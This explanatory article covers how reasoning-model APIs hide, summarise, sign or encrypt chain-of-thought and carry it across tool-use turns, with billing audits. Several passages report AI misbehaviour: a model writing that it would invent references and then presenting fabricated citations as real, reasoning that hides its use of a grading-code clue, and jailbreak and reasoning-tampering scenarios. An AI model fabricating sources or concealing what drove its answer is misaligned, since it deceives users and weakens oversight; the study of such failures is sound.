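# Carrying hidden reasoning across turns in reasoning-model APIs

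## Reasoning tokens, turns and who stores the conversation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes long, private reasoning before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to such models through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let a developer's software send requests to a provider's servers and receive responses. The main commercial APIs do not let developers read the reasoning. Instead, many applications receive an encrypted copy and send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it left off.

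This arrangement took shape between September 2024 and December 2026, and people still argue about it. Providers hide the reasoning to stop competitors from copying it, and they also cite safety and policy. Developers want to understand and debug what their applications do, and some cannot leave any data with the provider.

### What a reasoning model writes

A reasoning model can work through a problem before it replies, while a model that answers in a single pass has to get everything right at the first attempt. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how the company's model Claude restates the problem, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, Claude divides 1071 by 462, which leaves a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21. It finds that 21 divides 147 exactly, and then writes its reply,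 21. The full text of this working is called the raw chain of thought.

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is roughly one word, or three to four characters, by the rule of thumb in the newsletter *Context Windows Aren't Memory*. Reasoning tokens make up the raw chain of thought. Anthropic calls them thinking tokens, and OpenRouter uses both names. OpenRouter is a gateway, which is software that passes requests from one application to several providers.

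OpenAI says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer combined. It bills reasoning tokens as output, although the customer never sees them. If a response reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays for a response with no visible text.

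An example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* shows the difference in billed output tokens. The prompt asks which of three words is Latin for "ant", and the correct answer is the letter C. Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning off and the start of the answer already supplied, produces one output token. Claude Opus 5.5, which always has reasoning available, produces 32 for the same letter.

### Why the model knows only the current request

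A model's context window holds all the text it can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory. Anthropic's recent models have a window of one million tokens, and its other models have 200,000. Reasoning takes up space in the window like any other text. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls context rot.

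The model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because the application, or a store at the provider, gives the model the earlier messages again each time. Those messages can include replies the model never wrote. Anthropic lets developers write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and in one example in its documentation, Claude continues a conversation from a greeting it didn't produce.

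Providers bill resent conversation history as input. Prompt caching reduces this cost by briefly storing the provider's processed form of the start of a prompt. A later request that begins with exactly the same text then costs less and returns sooner. If that text changes, the saving is lost from the point of the change onward. Cached tokens still take up space in the context window.

### The weather in Paris

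Most of the difficulty with hidden reasoning arises when a model uses tools. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives nearly the simplest possible example. A user asks, "What's the weather in Paris?" The model has no current weather data, but the application has a function called `get_weather`, and it sends the API both the question and a description of that function.

The response to this first request contains reasoning (the user wants the current weather, and a suitable function exists) and a tool call, which is a request for the application to run `get_weather` for Paris and return the result. The model cannot run the function, so its response stops there. The application runs it and gets 88°F.

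The application then sends a second request with three messages: the user's question, the model's response exactly as it arrived, and the result of the tool call. The model now answers that it is 88°F (31°C) in Paris.

A turn is everything from a user message to the model's finished answer, including any tool calls in between. Each request and its response within a turn is a step. The Paris exchange, in which the user sees one question and one answer, is one turn of two steps. Google's *Thought Signatures* distinguishes in much the same way between a complete exchange of user and model and the smaller actions within it.

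Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" inconsistently. Its rule counts a whole tool-use loop as one turn, but its walk-through calls this same exchange a "two-turn" round trip. The API also labels the tool result as a "user" message, though no user wrote it. What counts as a turn matters because several of the providers' rules apply within a turn and others between turns.

After the first response is sent, the reasoning survives only if somebody stores it. If the second request leaves it out, the model receives the question, the tool call and the temperature the tool returned, but not its reasoning for making the call. In the Paris example this hardly matters, because the question explains the call.

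It matters more in Anthropic's next example, where the user asks what 150 units at $50 each would bring in and how that compares with average monthly revenue. The model calls a calculator, which returns $7,500, then queries a database, which returns $5,200, and answers that the total is 44% above the average. That is one turn of three steps, and the model had already planned the database query in its reasoning before the first call. If it loses that reasoning, it must work out the plan again from the question and the intermediate results. That would be easy here, but an agent that has spent dozens of steps looking for a bug may have ruled out several explanations without mentioning them in its visible output. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have to rule them out again, at the customer's expense.

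A follow-up such as "What about tomorrow?" starts a new turn. Providers have changed their practice over time on whether to carry the reasoning about today's weather into that turn.

### Stored conversations and stateless use

One solution is for the provider to store the whole conversation, including the reasoning. OpenAI's Responses API saves each response for 30 days by default, and the next request can include the previous response's identifier. The second Paris request then needs only that identifier and the tool result, because the question, the tool call and the reasoning are already on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also offers conversation objects, which are not subject to the 30-day limit. OpenAI still bills for all earlier input in the chain with each new request.

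The alternative is stateless use, in which the API stores nothing for the next request and each request must include the whole conversation. Anthropic's Messages API works this way by default. A newer beta feature, message threads, lets Anthropic store the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

Customers with a zero data retention arrangement have to work statelessly. Under such an arrangement, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses at rest after it returns the response. For its own zero data retention customers, OpenAI treats the storage setting as off even when a request tries to turn it on. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists the kinds of data these organisations handle, including financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research.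 Some of them cannot let the provider keep a copy because of legal duties or promises to their own clients.

Using the API statelessly, with storage switched off, does not by itself give a customer zero data retention. The customer can no longer refer back to earlier responses, but OpenAI by default still keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Even under a zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic may keep content that its automated safety systems flag for up to two years, and OpenAI retains images that it flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also excludes its Fable and Mythos models from zero retention, requiring 30 days' retention unless it expressly authorises an exception.

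Other applications need control over their history for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. A long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary to save space (called compaction), insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* accepts that such edits have legitimate uses. Some developers also want conversations to be portable. On OpenAI's developer forum, the post *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* describes an application that switches between projects partway through a conversation and resumes conversations after more than 30 days. Its developer needed the application to carry its own copy of the conversation rather than rely on one stored at OpenAI.

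All these applications hold the question, the tool call and the result themselves. They need some way to hold the reasoning too.

### Readable, summarised or encrypted reasoning

An API can return the reasoning as readable text, which the application stores with the other messages and sends back. A developer can then read it to find out why the model asked for the weather in Paris, Texas. OpenAI does this with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and run. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the text to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal private instructions from the developer. Among commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, but the Claude 4 models return a summary.

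A reasoning summary is a readable, condensed version of the raw chain of thought. In OpenAI's sample, the question is what the capital of France is. The summary contains three points: this is a well-known fact, a hint of the city's charm might be nice, and a brief, direct answer is best. The model's answer is one sentence long.

Summaries give a developer some idea of the model's reasoning, but they are a poor way to carry it forward because they leave out details the model may need at the next step. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The customer still pays for the full reasoning tokens, so the billed token count does not match the visible text.

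Alternatively, the API can return the reasoning in encrypted form, as a long, unreadable string that the application stores and sends back unchanged. Google calls its version a thought signature, and its *Thought signatures* describes these as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends encrypted content to developers who cannot use the API statefully. In the Paris example, the application would keep the question, the encrypted string, the tool call and the temperature. On the second request, the provider's server decrypts the string and adds the original reasoning back to the model's input.

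The model can use an encrypted block but a reader can't, and the reverse is roughly true of a summary, so APIs often send both. A response in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* contains an encrypted string and a short summary headed "Formulating a short introduction". Neither helps much with an exact diagnosis. If the model picked the wrong Paris because of one mistaken assumption, the summary may not mention that assumption, and the developer can't read the block that contains it. Carrying the block can also cost money. Anthropic bills reasoning as output when the model writes it, and again as input in later requests if the model is one that keeps earlier reasoning in its context.

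The provider needs to keep the reasoning secret and also detect tampering, because the application holds the block between requests and could try to alter it or forge one, presenting invented reasoning to the model as its own. Authenticated encryption does both. The provider encrypts the text with a secret key that never leaves its servers, and also uses a secret key to compute a check value that depends on every part of the encrypted text. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the value. If anyone has changed even one character, the values won't match, and nobody can produce a matching value without the key.

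The holder of a block can therefore store, copy, return or delete it, but cannot read it, or change it without detection, and the provider can check that it made the block. Anthropic says that its blocks contain the full reasoning in encrypted form and that, when a block is returned, the API verifies that Claude generated it. Such a check confirms a block's origin but does not by itself tie the block to the conversation that produced it.

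## OpenAI's o1 hides its reasoning and discards it between turns (September 2024)

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In ChatGPT, users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning. Developers using the API could see neither the reasoning nor a summary. They received the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens they were paying for.

### OpenAI's reasons for hiding the text

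OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), lists user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as considerations in the decision to hide o1's reasoning, but it gives an argument only for monitoring.

OpenAI's argument for hiding the raw chain of thought starts from the stated assumption that it is legible and faithful (that it reflects what really produces the answer). If so, OpenAI can read it to check, for instance, whether the model is trying to manipulate the user, but only if the model writes freely. If OpenAI penalised the model during training for mentioning manipulation in its reasoning, the model might stop manipulating people or only stop mentioning it, and someone reading the reasoning could not tell which. OpenAI therefore says it cannot train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought. Without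 that training, the model may write things in its reasoning that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as part of a recipe for explosives before it refuses a question about them. OpenAI does not want users to see an "unaligned" chain of thought, so it hides the text.

The need to monitor the reasoning is a weak argument for hiding it. Monitoring requires OpenAI to read the reasoning and leave it untrained, and OpenAI could do both while letting other people read it. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that untrained text is unfit to show. Showing the reasoning could indirectly undermine monitoring, because users' complaints would put pressure on OpenAI to clean it up in training, which would make it less useful for monitoring. That seems a reasonable worry, but OpenAI does not raise it in the post.

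Even if the raw chain of thought was unfit for the public, OpenAI could have shown it to o1's API developers on the condition that they not show it to end users. It later set out this distinction for its gpt-oss models, whose raw chain of thought is for developers but not for end users. OpenAI could also have filtered out the offending passages and shown the rest. A filter would miss some things, and the gaps would reveal which questions had triggered it. Still, OpenAI relied on a similar safeguard in ChatGPT. The o1 system card, its report on the model's safety testing, says that it trained the summarising model to avoid disallowed content.

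Another passage of the launch post is hard to reconcile with the monitoring argument, which calls for training no policy compliance onto the chain of thought. In the post's safety section, OpenAI credits "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" with making the model safer. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, against 71.4% for the older GPT-4o. Perhaps OpenAI taught the model to consult the rules as it reasoned but did not penalise it for what the reasoning contained. The post does not make that distinction, and even if so, OpenAI had shaped the reasoning to some degree.

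Of OpenAI's stated reasons, competitive advantage best explains why paying developers saw none of o1's reasoning, and the explanation requires none of these steps. If developers could see it, a rival could open an account, collect the reasoning and train its own model on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI was also interested in monitoring the reasoning, and it lists such monitoring among its layers of defence in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. OpenAI does not explain how hiding the reasoning improves user experience, and an interface could keep the text collapsed until someone asks for it.

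OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. It said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to include in its answer any useful ideas from its reasoning.

### Developers object, and OpenAI warns users who probe

On the day of the launch, the developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he was "not at all happy" with the policy. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on reasoning it had paid to develop. He wrote that interpretability and transparency are everything to someone who builds software on language models, and that hiding how the model had evaluated a complex prompt felt like "a big step backwards".

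Hiding the reasoning also makes prompts harder to debug. If a model breaks one of ten rules in a prompt, it may have overlooked the rule, misread it or put another rule first, and each of these needs a different fix. The developer sees only a token count and has to guess which one happened.

Some users tried to get the model's reasoning by asking for it. OpenAI left it out of the response, but the model has its reasoning in context while it writes the answer, so users might hope to persuade it to repeat some. Within a week of the launch, OpenAI was emailing warnings to such users. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users Who Probe ChatGPT o1* (2024) summarises Benj Edwards's original report for Ars Technica. PC Gamer quoted the email, in which OpenAI told recipients to "halt this activity" and warned that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning" after further violations.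 An X user called thebes reported getting the warning for using the words "reasoning trace". At Futurism, Frank Landymore called the threats a glaring example of how far OpenAI had moved from its early support for open source.

The email threatened users with the loss of the reasoning models, a narrower penalty than the bans reported in headlines. It is unclear what triggered the warnings, since the reports rely on what users said on social media. If thebes was right about the phrase, OpenAI was also warning people who had only mentioned the reasoning.

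### Why the reasoning did not survive the turn

Developers used o1 through Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface. The application sends a list of messages, each labelled with its author's role, and receives a new message. At launch, o1 accepted only user and assistant messages. Willison noted that it did not support system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), tools, image inputs or streaming, and that only accounts that had spent at least $1,000 on the API could use it.

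An assistant message in this format had a place for the visible answer but none for the reasoning behind it, so an application could neither receive the reasoning nor return it with its next request. The developer Sean Goedecke later argued that Chat Completions was a simple and perfectly good format that nobody had designed for "an inference provider that keeps secrets from the user". Goedecke criticized OpenAI for marketing its newer Responses API as simpler and more flexible when its real purpose was to work around the hidden reasoning, but did not object to the secrecy itself.

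OpenAI's server discarded the reasoning at the end of each turn. Because o1-preview could not call tools, every turn was a single step, so the server discarded the reasoning after every response. If a user asked for a complicated work rota and then wanted Tuesday and Thursday swapped, the model still had the finished rota but not the arrangements it had rejected.

OpenAI explained why it discards reasoning in a guide for two later models, o3 and o4-mini. It said developers need not return earlier reasoning items in ordinary conversations because "the model is trained to produce the best output without them". The guide makes an exception for tool calls, which OpenAI's reasoning models could make by then. When a model calls a tool, the application has to return the reasoning until the turn is finished. If the application also sends reasoning from earlier turns, the API ignores it.

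A model trained without old reasoning in its context might well do worse with it, so it makes sense to discard the reasoning for such a model. But a model trained to use its earlier reasoning might do better still. The guide has no comparison between the two, so there is no evidence in it that discarding the reasoning is the better policy. Providers began to reverse the rule in late 2025.

Discarding the reasoning saved space, since keeping five responses that each used the 25,000 tokens OpenAI suggests reserving would add 125,000 tokens to the conversation. But it also interferes with prompt caching. When a new turn starts, the API removes reasoning that was in the prompt during the previous turn's tool calls, so the prompt no longer matches the cached text after the point where the reasoning was removed.

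### Paying for tokens that customers cannot read

The response object that OpenAI prints in the same guide shows what a developer gets for the money. The request, to o4-mini, is "tell me a joke". The reply is a one-liner about atoms, which nobody should trust because they make up everything. The usage figures at the end of the object are these:

| Tokens | Count |
|---|---|
| Input | 10 |
| Output, total | 148 |
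| Of which reasoning | 128 |
| Remaining output | 20 |

Reasoning makes up 86% of the billed output tokens. A developer can roughly check the count of 20 for the joke by running its text through OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They can't do the same for the 128 reasoning tokens, because the object's entry for the reasoning contains only an identifier and an empty summary.

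Harder problems cost more. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) print the same model's Chat Completions response to a problem about a ship's speed. It used 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 of them for reasoning. (Both reasoning counts, 128 and 2,624, are multiples of 64, so OpenAI may be counting in blocks.) They also cite a run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They estimate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would have added more than $12,000 to that bill.

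### Attempts to audit the count from outside

In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed two ways to check such bills. One, *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the provider use a model chosen by the auditor to convert each reasoning token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The provider then computes a short code, called a hash, from each embedding and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. It gives this last hash to the auditor as a commitment. The auditor can then pick tokens at random, ask for their embeddings and the neighbouring hashes, and recompute the final hash. If it matches, those tokens were part of what the provider committed to.

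A provider could still fill the structure with junk, so CoIn also tests for relevance. One small neural network judges whether sampled tokens fit the block of text around them, and another judges whether the block fits the answer. Sun and colleagues tested the system on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read and count. The audit caught 94.7% of cases on average when they added three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, but 40.1% when they forged only 10% of the tokens.

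The network that compares blocks with answers also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, and the one that compares tokens with blocks rejected about 17%. A full audit combines many such scores, so these are not its overall false-alarm rates. Still, some genuine reasoning is hard to recognize because it has little to do with the final answer. After a false alarm, the provider has to show the user the original text, which it wanted to keep private. The audit also requires the provider to agree to take part.

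Wang and colleagues designed their system, PALACE, to need less cooperation from the provider. It estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer alone. The auditor trains a small language model on examples with known token counts, then flags bills that differ too much from the estimate. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true count. The best version for each subject was correct 88% of the time on general questions, 65% on coding, 64% on mathematics and 60% on medicine.

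Those margins are too wide to check a single request. A 20% overcharge on a mathematics problem would be indistinguishable from ordinary estimation error. The errors partly cancel over many requests, and with one of the larger models Wang and colleagues used, the estimated totals were off by 6% to 14%, depending on the subject. PALACE also depends on the provider honestly releasing a sample of prompts with their full reasoning.

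In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider and were able to pass both audits. In the most extreme case against CoIn, they overstated the reasoning tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of $1,569. Against PALACE, they corrupted the training sample and raised the auditor's estimates by 247%. They also passed a third audit, a statistical test for services that show the full reasoning, while overstating the total by 51%. Even visible text doesn't determine the token count, because a tokenizer can often split the same text in more than one way.

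Hoque and colleagues say all three audits fail for the same reason. Each tests something related to the count, such as whether the text is relevant, using evidence that the provider supplies or influences. Better classifiers make cheating harder, but they cannot prove that the model generated a given text while answering a given request. That proof requires tying the count to the computation itself. Secure hardware could verify which program ran, the provider could supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or an independent party could run the request again. Hoque and colleagues discuss these options but do not build them, and they note that the cost at scale is an open problem. Their experiments show how a dishonest provider could inflate a bill, but are not evidence that OpenAI or any other company has done so.

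Even an accurate count would not show whether the model needed all those tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied providers that report every token correctly but secretly steer the model into writing more. In experiments on four open models, each of five methods made the output more than ten times longer, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average.

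Their audit sends a service the same question with and without a request to set out the steps. The request normally makes the answer much longer, but it adds little if the service is already padding its answers. Chen and colleagues tested 15 services that resell access to OpenAI's GPT models, and the audit flagged seven. All seven were selling models from the GPT-5 family, while the four services that offered the older GPT-4o mini all scored zero, so some of the signal may come from how the newer models write. But the model can't fully explain the results, because the audit flagged only four of the five services that advertised GPT-5.4 mini. Chen and colleagues stress that a flag does not prove intent.

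Their test works only on output the customer can see, so it cannot detect whether a model's hidden reasoning was longer than necessary. Customers can limit tokens or spending, which caps the loss but doesn't show whether the reasoning was padded.

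## DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show their reasoning (January to April 2025)

On 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek rated as equal to o1. Anyone could download R1 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and anyone with an API account could read its reasoning. DeepSeek (2025) also changed its terms to let customers train other models on the API's output. Five weeks later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also showed its reasoning but had strict rules about sending that reasoning back to the API.

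### DeepSeek returns the reasoning but won't take it back

R1's API used the Chat Completions format with one extra field, `reasoning_content`, which held the raw chain of thought. The answer was in `content`. DeepSeek said it gave users the chain of thought so that they could "view, display, and distill it". This invited distillation, the use that OpenAI had most reason to prevent. DeepSeek also released six small models that it had distilled from R1 itself.

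In DeepSeek's sample code, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.8 is greater, and then how many Rs there are in "strawberry". With the second question, the application sends the first question and its answer but leaves out the reasoning, which the API returns in a field called `reasoning_content`. If the application includes that field, the API rejects the request with a 400 (invalid request) error. This mistake is easy to make because the API returns the answer and the reasoning in one message, and a developer who adds the whole message to the history triggers the error.

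DeepSeek's explanation was that the API does not put reasoning from earlier rounds into the model's context. Returning the reasoning would therefore be pointless, but that doesn't explain why the API should refuse the request instead of ignoring the reasoning. The same API silently ignores settings that R1 doesn't support, such as temperature (which controls randomness), to stay compatible with existing software. Perhaps DeepSeek wanted developers to know that the model would not see the old reasoning. DeepSeek later relaxed the rule, and under its *Thinking Mode* the API ignores returned reasoning from turns without a tool call.

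DeepSeek may have discarded the reasoning to save space in the context window. An early Chinese version of its documentation gave the context length as 64,000 tokens, not counting reasoning, and said the reasoning for one response could reach 32,000. If kept, the reasoning from two responses of that length would have filled the window. R1's API also had no tool calls at first, so every turn was a single step, as with o1-preview, and the model never had to pause mid-turn and resume its reasoning.

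### OpenAI shows ChatGPT users more

In early February, OpenAI began showing more of the reasoning of o3-mini, its newest reasoning model. *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, an eWeek article, quotes OpenAI's X post announcing an "updated chain of thought" for free and paid users, but eWeek captioned OpenAI's sample as a chain of thought summary. The update changed what people read in ChatGPT and did not affect what an application could carry from one request to the next.

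TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents the change as a response to R1. The timing fits, but OpenAI doesn't mention DeepSeek in the words eWeek quotes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said in a Reddit Q&A that the company was on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its research, but this is weak evidence about why OpenAI changed how it displays reasoning. TechTalks also notes that the earlier high-level overview made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts, which was Willison's complaint about o1.

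### Why Anthropic showed the raw text

Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February and let users see its raw reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons for making it visible. The first is trust, since people can check an answer more easily when they can see how Claude reached it. The second is alignment research, in which Anthropic had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. The third is that the reasoning is interesting to read, and some of Anthropic's mathematicians and physicists found it eerily similar to their own.

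Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* includes an example of a contradiction that visible reasoning can expose. A user asked for a scientific paper on sugar and the human body, with references. In its reasoning, Claude wrote that it would "invent credible scientific references". The finished paper listed over 20 works cited and presented them all as real, but many did not exist. Someone who saw only the paper would have had to look up the references to find this out.

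Anthropic left Claude's reasoning fairly free, as OpenAI had with o1, but chose to show it rather than hide it. Anthropic did not apply Claude's usual character training to the reasoning, because it wanted Claude to have as much leeway as possible to find the answer. OpenAI had argued that reasoning left untrained in this way might contain things its policies forbid. When Anthropic tested Claude with harmful requests, it found that the reasoning broke Anthropic's policies less often than the final answers did. Anthropic gives no figures and compared the two in only one model, but the result counts against hiding all of a model's reasoning on those grounds.

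Anthropic also had reservations about showing the reasoning. Untrained reasoning sounds detached and contains wrong or half-baked ideas, which some users would find frustrating. Anecdotally, seeing the reasoning also made it easier to work out how to jailbreak the model, or get around its refusals. More speculatively, Anthropic worried that a model that learns in training that people will read its thoughts might think differently or hide some of them. Anthropic did not mention competitors training on the reasoning when it explained its decision.

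Anthropic's most serious reservation was about faithfulness. To test this, it gave Claude multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, MMLU and the harder GPQA, with and without a clue pointing to a particular answer. It kept only the cases in which Claude switched to that answer when given the clue, because the clue had very probably caused the switch. The score was the share of these cases in which Claude's reasoning acknowledged the clue's influence, with 1 meaning all of them.

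| Clue | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| A person suggests the answer | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Claude's own previous response gives it | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| A visual pattern marks correct answers | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| The question's metadata contains it | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Code for grading the question reveals it | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The prompt offers it as improperly obtained | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.19 |

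Claude never acknowledged taking an answer from the grading code, which is one of the behaviours a safety monitor would most want to catch. Anthropic again reported negative results in a follow-up study that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system card's test covers only six clues and one type of question, and Anthropic stresses that leaving out a clue is not the same as deception. Still, these results limit what a developer can learn from readable reasoning. Text that shows Claude misreading a rule in the prompt is a useful lead, but a rule the text doesn't mention may have affected the answer anyway.

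Anthropic called the visible reasoning a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models. It suggested that a model could keep its reasoning out of view by default but answer truthfully when asked about it. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic moved to showing summaries of the reasoning.

### Signatures and redacted blocks

When a developer turned on extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned a list of blocks. The first was usually a thinking block, with readable text in its `thinking` field and a long string of characters in its `signature` field. A text block with the answer, or a tool call, came next.

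Anthropic described the signature as a cryptographic token that verifies that Claude generated the block, and the API checked it whenever an application sent the block back. Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the signature, but a provider can verify a block's origin without encrypting the text by using the kind of check value found in authenticated encryption. When the API sent a response piece by piece, the signature came at the end of the block, so software that collected only the readable text could not send the block back.

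Some reasoning was unreadable even in this format. A classifier, a program trained to recognise harmful content, checked the reasoning as Claude wrote it. If the classifier flagged content on subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, the API encrypted part or all of the reasoning and returned it in the `data` field of a redacted thinking block. The application sent this block back like any other, and the server decrypted it so that Claude could continue with its reasoning intact. Customers paid the same rate for redacted tokens as for readable ones.

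In the system card's example, a user tries to jailbreak Claude into writing code that steals login cookies from a website's visitors. Claude's reasoning contains the full code when the safeguard is off, but the readable text stops just before the code starts when it is on. The final answer opens with the same words in both cases.

OpenAI had not chosen this option for o1. A redacted block shows that the classifier flagged something, but most users could read all of the reasoning most of the time, and Anthropic said it aimed to encrypt reasoning only rarely.

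### Why forbid changes to readable text?

Developers could read thinking blocks but could not edit them or rearrange consecutive ones. The rule follows from stateless use, where the only record of Claude's reasoning was the one developers sent back.

If Anthropic had allowed edits to Claude's reasoning, the user who wanted the cookie-stealing code could have replaced it with a passage in which Claude concludes that the user is an authorised security tester and decides to provide the code. Claude would then have continued from a conclusion it had never reached. Anthropic hints at this danger when it says that the signatures and redacted blocks let Claude reason with "minimal internal restrictions" while maintaining safety standards and a stateless API. Anthropic also barred developers from writing the beginning of Claude's response while extended thinking was on.

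Anthropic's documentation gives more space to continuity between the steps of a turn. Edited reasoning might no longer fit the tool call that followed it.

The signature kept developers from misleading the model by altering its reasoning, but they could still invent earlier replies for Claude, as the Messages API allows, or lie in the question. Honest developers couldn't correct a mistaken assumption in the reasoning either, and had to point it out in a later message. The signature also did not stop competitors from copying the reasoning text.

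### The Paris question in Claude's format

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first request in the Paris example also sets a thinking budget, which is a target for how many tokens Claude may spend on reasoning. Anthropic uses newer models in its version of the example, but the layout is the same. Shortened, the response contains these two blocks:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "thinking",
    "thinking": "The user wants to know the current weather in Paris...",
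    "signature": "BDaL4VrbR2Oj0hO4..."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_use",
    "name": "get_weather",
    "input": {"location": "Paris"}
  }
]
```

In its second request, the application returns both blocks unchanged, along with the temperature. The API checks the signature and gives Claude its reasoning back. It now bills that reasoning as input, which cost $3 per million tokens, compared with $15 for output. Claude then gives the temperature without reasoning further. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned only at the start of a turn and not after tool results, so in a longer task that first block might contain the plan for every later step. If the user then asks about tomorrow, a new turn starts, and the API removes the old reasoning and doesn't charge for it.

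If the application leaves out the thinking block, the second request fails. A user of Discourse, which is software for running online forums, posted the error in the thread *Error using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Discourse AI plugin*:

```text
messages.1.content.0.type: Expected `thinking` or
`redacted_thinking`, but found `tool_use`.
```

The API counts from zero, so `messages.1.content.0` means the first block of the second message. That message is Claude's response, and the plugin had sent it back with the tool call first. According to the rest of the error message, the final assistant message must start with a thinking block unless thinking is turned off. The chat application TypingMind had the same problem. Its *Recent updates on new issues, troubleshooting, and incidents* has an entry for 19 March 2025 about plugins not working with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode. In that case, the first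 block was `text` instead of the reasoning, presumably because Claude had written a sentence before calling the tool.

DeepSeek's API returned an error if an application sent the reasoning back, while Anthropic's returned an error if an application left it out during tool use. Software that supported both models needed separate code for each.

### Losing the redacted blocks

A subtler bug affects applications that do return the reasoning. If the code keeps only text, tool calls and blocks of type `thinking`, it drops any reasoning the classifier flags, because that reasoning arrives in a block of type `redacted_thinking`. Redaction is rare, so the developer may never see the failure in testing. Anthropic therefore published a test prompt that triggers a redacted block.

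Anthropic may have made the mistake more likely by telling developers that they could filter out redacted blocks when showing reasoning to users. This is harmless if the application keeps a complete copy for the API, but if it sends the filtered list back instead, the redacted reasoning is lost. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, filtering by type and rebuilding the message are the most common causes of an error stating that thinking blocks in the latest assistant message "cannot be modified".

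With newer models, the API doesn't always return an error when reasoning is missing. *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), a notebook of sample code that Anthropic has since updated for Claude Sonnet 5.5, warns that the API accepts a response with all its thinking blocks left out. Claude then continues without the reasoning behind its tool call. Dropping only some of a run of consecutive blocks from the latest message is still not allowed. Losing all the blocks is therefore harder to notice than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the request succeeds and the only symptom may be a worse answer.

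Providers' documentation conflicts on whether redacted blocks still occur. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces them and that Claude 4 models do not. Anthropic's current documentation says that the API might still return them and tells developers to preserve them. The best evidence is a run on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Albert's *Extended thinking* (2025). Given the test prompt, which is designed to trigger redaction, the API returned one redacted block, followed by a text block in which Claude said the prompt "doesn't trigger any special behavior on my end". The format is therefore still in use and applications have to handle it, but the run doesn't show how often redaction happens in ordinary use.

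## OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning to applications that store nothing (2025)

R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned reasoning that customers could read. OpenAI still kept its models' reasoning hidden, and its Chat Completions format could not carry reasoning in any form. On 11 March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released a second interface that could carry reasoning, the Responses API. In April it added o3 and o4-mini, which call tools in the middle of their reasoning and so lose more when that reasoning is discarded between steps. At first, an application could carry reasoning forward only if OpenAI stored it. On 21 May, OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) announced encrypted reasoning items for customers who could not allow OpenAI to store the reasoning.

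### Reasoning as an item in the output

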